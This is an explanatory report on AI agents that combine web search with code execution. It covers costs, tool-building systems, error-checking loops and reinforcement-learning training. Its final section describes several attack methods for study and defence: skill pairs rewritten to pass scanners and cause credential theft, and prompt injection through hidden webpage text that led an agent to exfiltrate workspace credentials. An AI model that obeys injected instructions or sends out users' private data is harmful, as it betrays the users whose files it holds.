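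Programs can also crash. In the blog experiment, 78% of code runs succeeded, and most failures came from overly complicated search patterns. The model usually fixed the error on the next attempt, but hard questions took more than nine minutes on average. Retries hurt most when the agent has few rounds. Qian and colleagues varied the round limit on 128 questions with Qwen3.8-Flash and found that programs did better than plain queries with 20 or more rounds. With 10 rounds, programs did slightly worse, at 35.2% against 39.1%. Across all the limits, 27 of the 640 runs with programs failed to execute properly, compared with one of the 640 with plain queries.

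A model can waste money even when its code works. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-Coder had apparently built the correct list of user pairs and stored it in a variable. But it kept checking, rebuilt the list several times with new calls to other models, and finally wrote out a wrong answer. The run cost $1.12, about 14 times as much as the search for the pageant winner.

For a question that takes one or two searches, the model may use more tokens writing a filter than the filter saves. Anthropic lets programmers turn off dynamic filtering so that the model calls search directly, and suggests they measure the cost on their own typical queries.

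## Finding methods and software on the web that extend what code can do

So far, search has mostly supplied facts that the model already knew how to use, but it can also supply the method. An agent can look up an unfamiliar program's commands, a published algorithm, a code library or a dataset, and then run code that uses it. How much this helps depends largely on whether the model already knew the method.

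### From a web page to a working function

Suppose a user gives an agent a file from an old weather logger, in the manufacturer's own binary format. With web search and code execution, the agent can find the manual and read that each record has 12 bytes, and that the fifth and sixth give the temperature in tenths of a degree. It can then write a short function that decodes a record and run it on the whole file. Without search, the agent would have to guess which bytes hold the temperature. Even with the manual, it couldn't decode thousands of records without running code. As long as the sandbox keeps the function, the agent can use it on other files from the same logger or build it into a larger program.

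The harness still offers the same two tools, but programs in the sandbox can now call one more function. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *DynaSaur*, write this growth as

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ ∪ f(aₜ),

where aₜ is the program that the agent runs at step t, f(aₜ) is the set of functions the program defines, and Aₜ is everything the agent has written so far. Installing a library makes its functions available too. Nobody can list all these functions beforehand, because they depend on the task, the model's choices and what the web contains that day.

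An agent saves the most work by installing a library, if the sandbox allows it. It can implement an algorithm described in a paper without installing anything, but it has to write all the code itself and may misread the description.

### Coscientist's coupling experiment

An early demonstration came from chemistry. Coscientist, which its developers described in a preprint in April 2023 and a journal article that December, used GPT-4 as a planner with four commands: search the web, run Python, look up documentation and operate laboratory equipment. (Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), is a different system.)

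The agent had to carry out two standard palladium-catalysed reactions, the Suzuki–Miyaura and Sonogashira couplings, each of which joins two carbon-based molecules. It worked with a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between small wells. One plate held solutions of the possible ingredients, from which the agent had to choose. The other plate stood on a heater-shaker that went on sale after GPT-4's training data ended.

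The planner started with a web search. A second language model ran the queries, read the pages and returned the conditions and proportions for each reaction. About half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia. The planner chose suitable ingredients, used Python to calculate the volumes and wrote a program for the robot.

That program failed because it used the wrong command name for the heater-shaker. The planner then consulted the robot's documentation through the documentation module, which used vector search to find the relevant sections. With the correct name, the program ran, and a chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

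Documentation is the module with the strongest evidence that it was necessary, since the same model failed the same task before reading the manual and succeeded afterwards. The developers didn't repeat the experiment without web search. In a separate test, they graded written procedures for seven common compounds. GPT-4 with search got full marks in every trial on four of them, but scored below some models without search on two others, perhaps because those two are so familiar. The developers didn't test the planner without Python either, and GPT-4 might have calculated the volumes in text, with some risk of error. Without the equipment command, the system could only have produced a written plan.

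Later laboratory agents have not made this routine. According to *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, most work with language models in catalysis is still at the proof-of-concept stage, with narrow tasks, hand-picked tools and substantial human oversight. Some agents now read and compute far more than Coscientist did. *Speak to a Protein* mentions Kosmos, which works for hours at a time, reads thousands of papers and runs tens of thousands of lines of analysis code per task. However, the paper also describes fully autonomous systems of this kind as a grand challenge.

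### Keeping functions for later tasks

Coscientist's commands stayed the same. In DynaSaur, the agent writes new Python functions when the existing ones are not enough, and the harness keeps them for later tasks. A full list of these functions could overflow the context window, so the agent gives each a one-line description and searches the descriptions when it needs one. The harness returns the ten closest matches. People also supplied a starting set of tools, including a web browser, a file reader and a tool that answers questions about images.

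Nguyen and colleagues tested DynaSaur on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants with 466 questions at three levels of difficulty. With GPT-4o, DynaSaur answered 38.2% of the test questions correctly. The best other system they re-ran with GPT-4o scored 29.0%, and GPT-4o without any agent software scored 9.3%. DynaSaur's score put it at the top of the public leaderboard in November 2024.

They then removed parts of the system and ran it on GAIA's 165 validation questions:

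| Starting tools made by people | Agent can write functions | Agent keeps earlier functions | Correct answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 69 | 41.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 64 | 38.8 |
| Yes | No | No | 58 | 35.2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 38 | 23.0 |
| No | Yes | No | 36 | 21.8 |

The starting tools mattered most. Including them in the otherwise complete system added 31 correct answers, while writing functions added six and keeping them added five. Differences of five or six questions could easily be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues report the two smaller gains as 10.36% and 7.81%, but these are relative increases. The gains are 3.6 and 3.0 percentage points.

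The table also allows a rough estimate of the interaction. Let b be the score of an agent with neither the starting tools nor the ability to write functions. Leaving aside the rows where the agent keeps functions, the interaction is

38.8 − 35.2 − 21.8 + b = b − 18.2.

The joint gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains only if b is above 18.2%. Nobody measured b on these questions, but GPT-4o alone scored 9.3% on the test set, so the joint gain was probably smaller than that sum. One likely reason is that DynaSaur's programs could reach the internet, so an agent without the browser could still fetch pages through code.

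The researchers also examined 22 tasks that the full system solved and the agent with only the starting tools did not. In 13 of them, the simpler agent lacked a working tool, and the full system succeeded by writing one. This is good evidence that writing new tools can help an agent solve tasks it would otherwise fail. But the full system's net lead was only 11 questions, so it must have failed about 11 that the simpler agent got right. Some of these losses may be due to random variation between runs.

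*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that starts with no tools. The system worked through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which are expert-level and cover many subjects. When it lacked a tool, one part of the system wrote the tool in Python, and after each batch of questions another part merged near-duplicates. It finished with only 97 tools. Growth in the number of tools had slowed, but it sped up again when the questions moved from mathematics towards the social sciences.

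The 97 tools carried over well to other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | New tools, starting from none | New tools, starting with the 97 | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 34 | 23 | +1.1 |
| FinSearchComp (finance) | 18 | 8 | +0.4 |
| xbench-ScienceQA | 13 | 0 | +3.7 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 16 | 0 | +0.9 |

The tools the agent used most included a web search, a page fetcher and a calculator. It had largely rebuilt what an ordinary harness supplies from the start. The possible functions are unlimited, but on these benchmarks a small set of general ones accounts for most of the use.

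Even when it started from nothing, Yunjue scored 73.5% on DeepSearchQA, against 56.6% for its underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, with web search and Python. The gap was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam (48.0% against 45.8%). These are a company's results for its own product. Li and colleagues took most of the comparison scores from other publications, and their harness also divides the work among several specialised agents, so the gains may not come from the new tools.

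### Turning open-source code into tools

An agent doesn't have to write every function from scratch if someone has already published the code. Alita, an agent from 2025, was built to exploit this. It works in five steps:

1. The model compares the task with its current tools and describes what is missing.
2. A web agent searches Google and the code-sharing site GitHub for software that could fill the gap.
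3. The model uses the instructions and code it finds to write a script for the task and another that installs the necessary packages.
4. The harness runs the script in a separate environment. If installation fails, it tries looser version requirements or fewer packages, and discards the tool if that doesn't help.
5. If the script works, the harness stores it in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that allows other agents to call it too.

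*Phronix* (2026), which presents a newer agent of this type, reports Alita's GAIA score as 75.15%, nearly twice DynaSaur's. The two agents used different models, so the gap can't be credited entirely to the tool-building method. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, Alita scored 43.6%, compared with 72.7% when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

Alita's developers didn't test it without web search, so it's unclear how much the code it found contributed. They gave the tools it built to another open-source agent, whose GAIA score rose from 27.9% to 33.9% with GPT-4o and from 21.8% to 29.1% with GPT-4o-mini, gains of ten and twelve questions. But Alita had built those tools while working on GAIA, so they may be less useful for other questions.

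Building a tool is wasteful if a suitable one already exists, so *MCP-Zero* (2025) proposes that an agent first look through the available tools and build a new one only if none fits. *Phronix* turns the steps an agent has learned into executable tools if they always run the same way, and keeps anything that needs judgement as written guidance for the model.

Converting published code is harder than finding it. Di, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRosella*, measured how often a system could turn a scientific code repository, a project's collection of files on GitHub, into tools an agent can call. A conversion counted as successful if it produced at least three working tools. These are the results for 122 repositories:

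| Method | Repositories converted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, one attempt | 10 | 8.2 |
| ToolRosella, first pass | 41 | 33.6 |
| ToolRosella, after three rounds of repair | 75 | 61.5 |
| Human engineers using GPT-5.3-Codex | 110 | 90.2 |

ToolRosella took about 7 minutes per repository, and the engineers took about 32. The 7 minutes appear to cover only the first pass, so they correspond to the 33.6% rather than the 61.5%.

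Di and colleagues then gave the finished tools to three other agents and changed nothing else about them. The average success rate on scientific tasks rose from 16.3% to 81.5% for RepoMaster, from 22.0% to 82.0% for OpenAgents and from 1.3% to 77.9% for OpenClaw. But the agents received a complete set of tools, including those that human engineers had made from the repositories ToolRosella couldn't convert, so the test shows how much the right tools help once they exist. An agent that had to find and convert the code during a task would do worse.

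### When the model already knows the method

Web search helps less if the model learned a good method in training. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, August 2026) gives an example from operations research, the mathematics of decisions such as how much stock to order. Baek asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a single algorithm for a whole class of problems, with up to an hour of computing time in a Python sandbox. Baek then repeated four of the runs with unlimited web search and everything else unchanged.

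One problem was to reorder stock when deliveries take several periods and the shop loses any sale it can't fill. The other three were to choose which products to offer so as to earn the most revenue, under different mathematical models of customer choice:

| Problem | Web searches | Result without search | Result with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering stock | None | Cost 1.27% below best benchmark | Cost 1.26% below best benchmark |
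| Products, mixed logit model | One | Optimal in all 628 cases | Optimal in all 628 cases |
| Products, nested logit model | One | Within 0.1% of best benchmark in all 971 cases | Within 0.1% of best benchmark in all 971 cases |
| Products, mixed logit with constraints | None | Matched best benchmark in all 1,794 cases | Matched best benchmark in all 1,794 cases |

In two of the four runs, the model never searched. In the other two, it made one query in the first turn, before it wrote any code, and opened well-known papers on the problem. The results didn't change, though the runs took considerably longer.

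The transcripts of the original runs suggest why. Without any search, the model began the nested logit problem by recalling a theorem about ranking products by revenue and noting that it doesn't hold in that setting. For the stock problem, it wrote an algorithm that orders

q = min{q̄, (T − m − γ√v)⁺}

units. Here q̄ is the largest order allowed, T is a target stock level, and m and v are the estimated mean and variance of the stock that will be left when the new order arrives. The ⁺ means that a negative result counts as zero. The program finds good values for T and γ by simulation. If γ is zero, this is a published rule called projected inventory-level control, so the model had come up with a known method and added a term for uncertainty.

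In another test, Baek gave the model no computing time while it designed the algorithms. Its product-choice algorithms were essentially as good as before, and the stock algorithm still beat the best benchmark in all six cases tested. But on one queueing problem, the cost rose from almost exactly the optimum to 9.7% above it. For that problem, knowing the literature didn't make up for being unable to test the algorithm.

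The search experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear from the table. The product-choice algorithms already matched the best benchmark, so search had almost nothing to improve. The stock problem may have had room for improvement, but the model didn't search there, so search results can't explain the difference between 1.27% and 1.26%. Repeated runs of that query without search also varied by up to 1.3 points. Baek tested only one model, with one run per problem, and leaves open whether models would do as well on problems with no established literature.

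Search would also find little on such problems. It should help most when a method is on the web but the model doesn't know it well because the method is new, obscure or specific to one version of a program, as with Coscientist's heater-shaker.

Software tasks that depend on outside knowledge fit this pattern. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, tested coding agents on 500 tasks from real repositories. They blocked access to the original repositories on the web so that an agent couldn't look up the solution. Most models did better with web search, but the gains were uneven. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, also did better when its prompt told it to make search part of its coding work:

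| Task | Default prompt (%) | Search prompt (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing scientific and engineering software | 41.7 | 61.1 | 19.4 |
| Fixing bugs that involve other repositories | 46.2 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| Adapting code to a new version of a package | 44.4 | 48.6 | 4.2 |
| Writing a repository from a full description | 61.6 | 61.7 | 0.1 |

The gain was largest where the task required specialist knowledge and almost zero where the task description already specified what to build. Because the comparison changed the prompt, it measures the effect of encouraging the agent to search, which may differ from the effect of giving it a search tool.

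### Missing packages and mismatched versions

A method the agent finds is useful only if the sandbox can run it. Baek's sandbox had Python's standard library, NumPy and SciPy, but no commercial optimisation software such as Gurobi. If the sandbox has no network connection, the agent can copy a short piece of code from a web page into it, but a large library or dataset won't fit in the context window.

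Even with a connection, ToolRosella failed to convert 81 repositories on the first pass, 61 of them because of a missing package or another fault in the software environment. Research code often depends on particular versions of other packages, which may conflict with newer ones or no longer be available. ToolRosella converted 34 of the 81 after three rounds of repair.

Search can help agents install software. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes an agent that sets up repositories so that their code runs. In an ablation, the agent did worse without its web-search tool, especially on Windows, where the commands are more complicated and projects often need extra packages. An internet connection also brings security risks, because downloaded packages can be malicious.

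Even when everything installs, the documentation may describe a newer or older version than the one in the sandbox. Chen and colleagues found that agents often failed to turn what they read into code that worked with the installed version. This may be why Codex gained only 4.2 points on adapting code to new package versions, although documentation for the change would seem to be what it needed.

If a newer version has renamed a function, the program stops with an error that the agent can try to fix. A function that keeps its name but behaves differently is more dangerous because old code still runs. For example, if an update to a statistics package changes the default formula for the standard deviation from dividing by n to dividing by n − 1, the same code will give a different answer. Alita loosens version requirements after a failed installation, which makes this kind of error more likely.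 An agent can reduce the risk by first printing the installed version number and then searching for the matching documentation.

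## Checking and correcting work by moving between the tools

When a renamed function stops its program, an agent with both tools can search the web for the error message. It can also run a test to check a function whose formula may have changed without causing an error. Moving between the tools lets an agent recover from mistakes that would otherwise ruin the task, provided that something reveals them, such as an error message or a failed test.

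### The feedback loop

Suppose the program for the rainfall question calls a function that the installed statistics package has renamed. The old function divided by n when it calculated a standard deviation. The agent could proceed like this:

1. The program stops, and the harness returns an error message with the name of the missing function.
2. The model searches for that message, adding the package's name and version number.
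3. A web page gives the new name and claims that the results are the same as before.
4. The model corrects the name and tests the function on the numbers 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. Their standard deviation is exactly 2 if the formula divides by n, and about 2.14 if it divides by n − 1.
5. If the test prints 2.14, the page's claim is false for this version. The model then searches for the setting that restores the old formula.

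Similarly, Coscientist looked up the correct heater-shaker command after a failed run, although it used stored documentation instead of the web.

The harness detects only the most basic failures. *Tools*, part of the manual for GEM, a software environment in which developers train agents, lists what the Python tool returns, which is the code's output, whether the model's reply contained a valid block of code, and whether that code gave an error. The search tool has a similar error flag, but it shows only that the search engine failed. Neither flag reveals a wrong number or a false web page, so the model has to come up with a test like the one in step 4.

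### A right answer from the wrong figure

*Tool-Star* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a run, published with some cuts, that shows how a check can miss an error. The agent had search and Python. Its question, from GAIA, asked for the 2023 population, according to Wikipedia, of the island that the longest-lived vertebrate is named after, to the nearest thousand.

The first search identified the Greenland shark. The model then searched for Greenland's population according to the latest statistics, leaving out the year and Wikipedia. The results gave 56,609 for January 2023, 55,840 for 2024 and two slightly lower figures for 2025. In its written reasoning, the model correctly chose the 2023 figure. It then wrote a program to round the number "for accuracy", but entered the 2024 figure instead. Python returned 56,000, which matched the benchmark's answer.

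If the model had copied the figure it chose, it would have answered 57,000 and been marked wrong. The program checked only the rounding, the easiest part of the task. Fetching the Wikipedia page would have been a better check, because the 2023 figure from the search didn't round to the expected answer either.

### How much retrying helps

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 70% of the time, running code reveals 90% of failures, and the agent gets up to three attempts. It tries again only if the step fails and the code reveals the failure, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The chance that the step eventually succeeds is

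0.7 × (1 + 0.27 + 0.27²) ≈ 0.94.

For a task with ten such steps, the loop raises the chance of success from about 3% (0.7¹⁰) to about 54% (0.94¹⁰), with an average of only 1.34 attempts per step. A moderate gain on each step thus produces a large jump in task success, which makes forecasting difficult.

Of the remaining 6% of failures per step, about 4 points are errors that the code didn't reveal and 2 points are cases where the agent ran out of attempts. Better detection therefore helps more than extra attempts:

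| Failures revealed | Attempts allowed | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 50% | 3 | 82% | 14% |
| 90% | 3 | 94% | 54% |
| 90% | No limit | 96% | 66% |
| 100% | 3 | 97% | 76% |

These figures are based on three assumptions: each retry has a 70% chance of success regardless of what went wrong before, the steps are independent of each other, and the check never rejects correct work.

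Real errors are often correlated, because a model that misunderstands a manual will probably misunderstand it again. Suppose the agent can never complete 20% of the steps and succeeds 87.5% of the time on the rest. A single attempt still succeeds 70% of the time on average, but three attempts now raise that only to 79%, and the chance of completing ten steps falls from 54% to 9%. Even with unlimited attempts and perfect error detection, the chance of completing all ten couldn't exceed 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

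The completion rate also depends on how the impossible steps are spread across tasks. If they all fall in the same fifth of tasks, the agent completes about 68% of all tasks, because the other tasks have no impossible steps.

A search that finds the right manual can make an otherwise impossible step easy, while running more variations of the program may never help.

### Training a model to switch tools

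Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to switch tools without anyone labelling the right moments. The model tries each question several times with both tools available, and a rule scores the attempts. Training then makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If searching before computing tends to produce correct answers, the model will do it more often.

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, in two main stages. They started with about 100,000 questions, most of them mathematical and the rest factual. They turned questions the model could answer without tools into examples of answering directly, and questions it could answer only with tools into examples of using them. They first trained the model to imitate about 54,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions it had failed both with and without tools.

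The reward R for each attempt was:

- −1 if the format was wrong
- 0 if the format was right but the answer was wrong
- the accuracy score, up to 1, if the answer was correct
- an extra 0.1 if the answer was correct and the model had used both search and Python.

The model made eight attempts per question, and the training method compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose two attempts are correct with both tools, two are correct with one tool and four are wrong. The average reward is 0.525, so the correct attempts are 0.575 above it with both tools and 0.475 above it with one, and the bonus makes little difference. But if all eight are correct and four used both tools, the bonus is the only difference between them. Because the method rescales rewards within each group, this small difference gets full weight and can teach the model to make unnecessary tool calls. Using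 hard questions for this stage reduces the risk. Good and lucky switching also earn the same reward, so an attempt like the Greenland one would earn the maximum of 1.1.

These are some of the results, in percent, with the average taken over five mathematical and five factual benchmarks. All the systems use the same 3B model:

| System | MATH500 (mathematics) | HotpotQA (facts) | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
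| No tools | 63.0 | 9.7 | 26.1 |
| Both tools, prompt only | 54.2 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| ToRL, trained with code | 72.0 | 37.9 | 37.8 |
| Search-R1, trained with search | 26.0 | 43.2 | 25.7 |
| ReCall, trained with both | 63.0 | 43.5 | 39.1 |
| Tool-Star, trained with both | 72.0 | 51.9 | 46.1 |

Without training, having both tools lowered the average score. Training on one tool gave uneven results, and Search-R1 did far worse at mathematics than the model without tools. (ToRL's score on HotpotQA is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers gave it retrieved documents for the factual questions.)

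Tool-Star did well on both kinds of question, but this is weak evidence that it can use the two tools together. Most of the questions seem to need only one tool, so an agent can get a high average by choosing the right tool for each. On MATH500, Tool-Star scored no higher than ToRL.

The ablations suggest that the bonus contributed little. On Bamboogle, a set of factual questions that take several steps, the full system scored 52.5. It scored 40.8 without the imitation stage, 43.9 without reinforcement learning and 50.3 without the bonus. Removing a stage in which the model learned from its own good and bad answers reduced the score to 48.3. The researchers also excluded search results and program output from the text the model learned to produce. When they included this material, the average reward soon collapsed to −1.

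*Kimi-Researcher* (2025), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, describes a larger agent with search, a text browser and code execution. Moonshot built training tasks that were impossible or much slower without particular tools. It rewarded correct outcomes and gave no bonus for using both tools. During training, the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. Moonshot doesn't report results with search or code removed, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from combining them.

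In a correct run with T steps, step i earned

r × γ^(T − i),

where r is the reward for the outcome and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Shorter correct runs therefore earn more for their early steps. This discourages aimless searching, but it also discourages checking. If γ were 0.95, one more step would cut the reward for every earlier step by 5%. An agent that is right 70% of the time would benefit from an extra check only if it raised that figure above 0.70/0.95, or about 74%.

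### Choosing the tasks and rewards

Training tasks should be hard enough to require tools but not so hard that the agent never succeeds. In *AgentFrontier*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) selected tasks this way for training by imitation. An agent made questions harder by alternating between web search and calculation. The researchers kept a question if a model without tools failed it and a stronger agent with tools solved it at least once in three attempts. This selects tasks that need tools, but not necessarily both web search and code execution.

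Developers also disagree on whether to reward tool use itself. *Visual-RFT++* (2026), which trains models to use tools on tasks with images, reports that removing the reward for code lowers F1 on its coding test by 15 points. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) instead aims to reduce unnecessary calls to search or Python. It ensures that some attempts at each question use no tools, so training can compare them with the others. It penalises tool use less on hard questions, where the agent may need to explore.

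Training on examples of switching can also help, at least with a related pair of tools. *OS-Helix* (2026) trained agents that can either operate a computer's screen or run code. Agents trained on demonstrations that mixed the two used code for 37.1% of their actions, compared with 11.7% for agents trained on the same number of screen-only demonstrations. The success rate was only slightly higher, at 60.6% compared with 57.6%.

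### Habits that nobody demonstrated

It is harder to show that a model discovered a pattern of switching between tools by itself. Tool-Star often checks its work with a tool, but its training examples already demonstrated this. Dong and colleagues inserted prompts to use a tool where the model wrote words such as "wait" or "not sure", and also after some answers.

Kimi-Researcher is a better candidate because it learned mostly from outcomes. Moonshot reports that several abilities emerged during training. According to Geeky Gadgets, a technology news site, the agent revises its hypotheses when sources conflict and verifies information before it answers. These descriptions don't show how often the agent does this or whether it improves the answers.

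*CodeScout* (2026) directly measured how agents' use of commands changed during training, although its agents search code repositories instead of the web. Early in training, its 14B model used a variety of commands to find and read files. After about 200 training steps, it relied mostly on two, one that searches text and one that can print selected lines. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow an agent's use of tools as well as broaden it.

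### ReThinker's solving and reviewing stages

A harness can also make the model review its work. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ReThinker*, built a system in which the model works from a Python environment and calls search and page parsing as functions. It has three stages:

1. In the solver stage, the model answers the question, then sees its final answer and tries again. Five of these attempts run in parallel.
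2. In the critic stage, the model receives a summary of each attempt with a list of possible faults. It can search and run code again before it writes a corrected answer.
3. In the selector stage, the model compares the five answers over several rounds. The harness changes their order each time, because models tend to favour certain positions.

These are the scores in percent, with text-only questions from each benchmark:

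| Benchmark | Questions | Gemini 3 Pro with tools | ReThinker with Gemini 3 Pro | ReThinker with OpenPangu-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 38.3 | 52.2 | 33.1 |
| GAIA | 103 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 72.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 |

Only the first gain is large enough to mean much, since the others amount to about three questions each. The first gain would shrink to about 6 points if measured against the Yunjue report's figure for Gemini 3 Pro, which is 45.8% on the full Humanity's Last Exam with search and Python. ReThinker also makes many more attempts than an ordinary agent, which probably explains some of its advantage.

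The researchers tested the stages on 500 of the exam's questions with OpenPangu-72B. The first solver round produced at least one correct answer for 190 questions, and the second raised this to 197. The critic raised it to 216 when given the summary and list of faults, but only to 202 when given just the final answer. The selector picked a correct answer for 141 questions after one judgement and for 153 with all its features. That is a gain of 2.4 percentage points in final accuracy, although the paper's text gives it as 5.6%.

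These results support detailed review, but they don't show how much search or code contributed, because no experiment tested the system without one or the other. The critic called tools 3.7 times less often than the solver, so some of its gain may come from rereading the reasoning rather than gathering new evidence.

The five answers were also far from independent. With Gemini 3 Pro on the full set of 2,158 questions, answers were correct 45% of the time on average. If the errors were independent, all five answers would be wrong on about 109 questions and correct on about 40. Instead, all five were wrong on 831 and correct on 543. These parallel attempts aren't retries after a detected error, but they show how unrealistic it is to assume that every attempt has the same chance of success on every question.

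### Where the loop fails

A check can repeat the original mistake if it rests on the same misunderstanding. An agent that thinks a table is in millions when it is in thousands will write a test that assumes the figures are in millions, and the test will pass. A check is more useful if it uses information the first attempt didn't. For example, many statistical tables print an annual total, so a program can add up the monthly figures and compare the sum with it. This would catch a misread digit, but not a mistake about the unit.

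ReThinker's selector had the same difficulty. When only one of the five answers was correct, the version with Gemini 3 Pro found it 30% of the time, not much better than the 20% expected from random choice. When four were correct, it chose one of them 97% of the time. The prompt included instructions to verify every answer with tools and not to follow the majority, but these instructions evidently weren't enough on hard questions.

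Search can also reinforce a false belief. Suppose a program crashes because of a wrong file path, but the agent assumes it ran out of memory. If the agent searches for ways to fix memory errors in that package, it will find plenty of advice, but none of it will show that memory caused the crash. Searching for the exact error message is safer. Tang and colleagues also instruct their selector to look for a second, independent source, but two pages can copy a figure from the same source. In the Greenland run, the figure the model wrongly used appeared twice in the search results, and the correct year's figure appeared once.

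Agents can also struggle to find where they went wrong. Tool-Star can return to an earlier point in its reasoning after a failed tool call, but the model often couldn't identify the faulty call. The researchers instead used a fixed rule that returns to the line before the call.

More rounds of review don't necessarily help. In the 500-question test, ReThinker's selector started with 141 correct choices. When the harness also showed it how confident the model had been in each earlier choice, the total rose to 148 after one extra round and 150 after three. Without this information, the total fell in the first extra round, then fluctuated and was 143 after three.

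Retrying is most dangerous when the agent can't complete the step at all. If the check detects 90% of failures and there is no limit on attempts, the agent retries until the check misses a failure, and then accepts a wrong result. This takes ten attempts on average. With a limit of three attempts, the agent accepts a wrong result 27% of the time and can report failure the rest of the time.

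## Misuse and security risks that the combination creates

An agent that tests its own work can catch mistakes, but it has much less protection against someone who wants it to do harm, whether the user or the author of a web page it reads. Combining web search with code execution is risky because search brings in text from strangers and code execution lets the agent act on it.

### How harmless parts can form a harmful whole

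Two tools that are harmless on their own can cause harm when an agent combines them, so a security review that examines each tool separately can miss this risk. For example, one program might read a settings file and another might send notices to an outside address. If the file contains passwords and the agent passes the first program's output to the second, the passwords leave the computer.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied an earlier version of this problem, in which someone splits a harmful task between separate models. The difficult but innocent parts go to a strong model with good safety training, and the easy but malicious parts go to a weaker model without it. Combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. The strong model never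 has to write anything malicious, so training it to refuse malicious requests doesn't prevent this misuse. In an agent with two tools, by contrast, a single model processes every step and could in principle detect the harmful goal.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, tested how often agents go wrong this way with skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions, scripts and reference material. Public marketplaces check each skill separately. The researchers collected 4,000 skills and chose eight harmful outcomes, such as stolen credentials or destroyed files. For each outcome, they picked 70 pairs of skills that together had the necessary functions, but neither had all of them alone. They ran the 560 pairs in a sandbox and counted an attack as successful only if the harm happened there.

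They also tried rewriting the skills. An automated process made small changes to the instructions, ran the pair again and kept the changes that brought it closer to the harmful outcome, provided each skill still passed a security scanner. The additions averaged only 42 tokens. These are the success rates in percent, with a task prompt that helped the agent connect the two skills:

| Skills | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
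|---|---|---|
| Both unchanged | 27.9 | 9.7 |
| First one rewritten | 47.1 | 19.3 |
| Second one rewritten | 37.9 | 14.4 |
| Both rewritten | 73.8 | 32.1 |

Three scanners each passed about 98% of the skills before the rewriting and between 92% and 97% afterwards.

The attacker in this experiment chooses the skills and writes the task, so the rates measure what a determined person can arrange. An ordinary user's risk is probably closer to the results for random pairs of skills with a prompt that mentioned only an innocent task, where about 17 of 560 pairs (3.1%) caused harm. With the same prompt, attacks using the chosen pairs succeeded 17.0% of the time when the skills were unchanged and 52.3% when they were rewritten, although the paper's discussion describes success under that prompt as low. The paper gives no success rates for an agent with only one skill of a pair, so some of the harm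 may come more from the agent's own tools than from the combination.

Zhou and colleagues offer their test set for trying out future vetting methods, but they propose no defence. They use a theorem on combined safety to argue that checking each skill separately can't be enough. Checking every combination isn't practical either, since 4,000 skills form about 8 million pairs. A check would probably have to happen when a user adds a skill to the ones already installed, or while the agent is running.

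### Prompt injection

An attacker doesn't have to choose the agent's tools or write its task. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. The blog post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the user's request and the fetched page reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The model is useful because it follows instructions in text, but it can't reliably tell whose instructions they are. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack that exploits the same flaw by getting a database to run a stranger's text as a command.

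An injected instruction can distort the answer of an agent that only searches. If the agent can also run code, the same instruction can make it open files, change them or start programs.

Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 demonstration of an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny, nearly invisible type on a web page that looked like a technical guide. The agent read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them to an outside site through its browser.

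### The lethal trifecta

For a theft like this, an agent needs access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison calls these the lethal trifecta. Which of them the two tools supply depends on the user's files and on the network settings:

| Setup | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and page fetches only | Anything the user has typed or pasted | Yes | Queries and page addresses |
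| Code only, no network | Files in the sandbox | Only if a stranger wrote one of the files | None |
| Both, sandbox without a network | Files in the sandbox | Yes | Queries and page addresses |
| Both, sandbox with an open network | Files in the sandbox | Yes | Any request a program can make |

Fetching a page can leak data because the request goes to whoever runs the site, and the address can include extra text. A search query is less useful to a thief because it goes to the search company. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts only addresses that are already in the conversation, so the model can't easily compose one that contains stolen data. In every setup, a link in the agent's answer can also leak data if the user clicks it.

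Suppose a user gives an agent a folder of bank statements and asks whether another bank would charge lower fees. An agent with code execution but no network access can read the statements but won't encounter a stranger's instructions, while an agent with only search may encounter such instructions but has no statements to leak. An agent with both tools could follow the instructions and send the statements to an attacker. Although only the attacker wants this leak, it is a joint capability in the strict sense because it requires both tools.

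### Design rules and their costs

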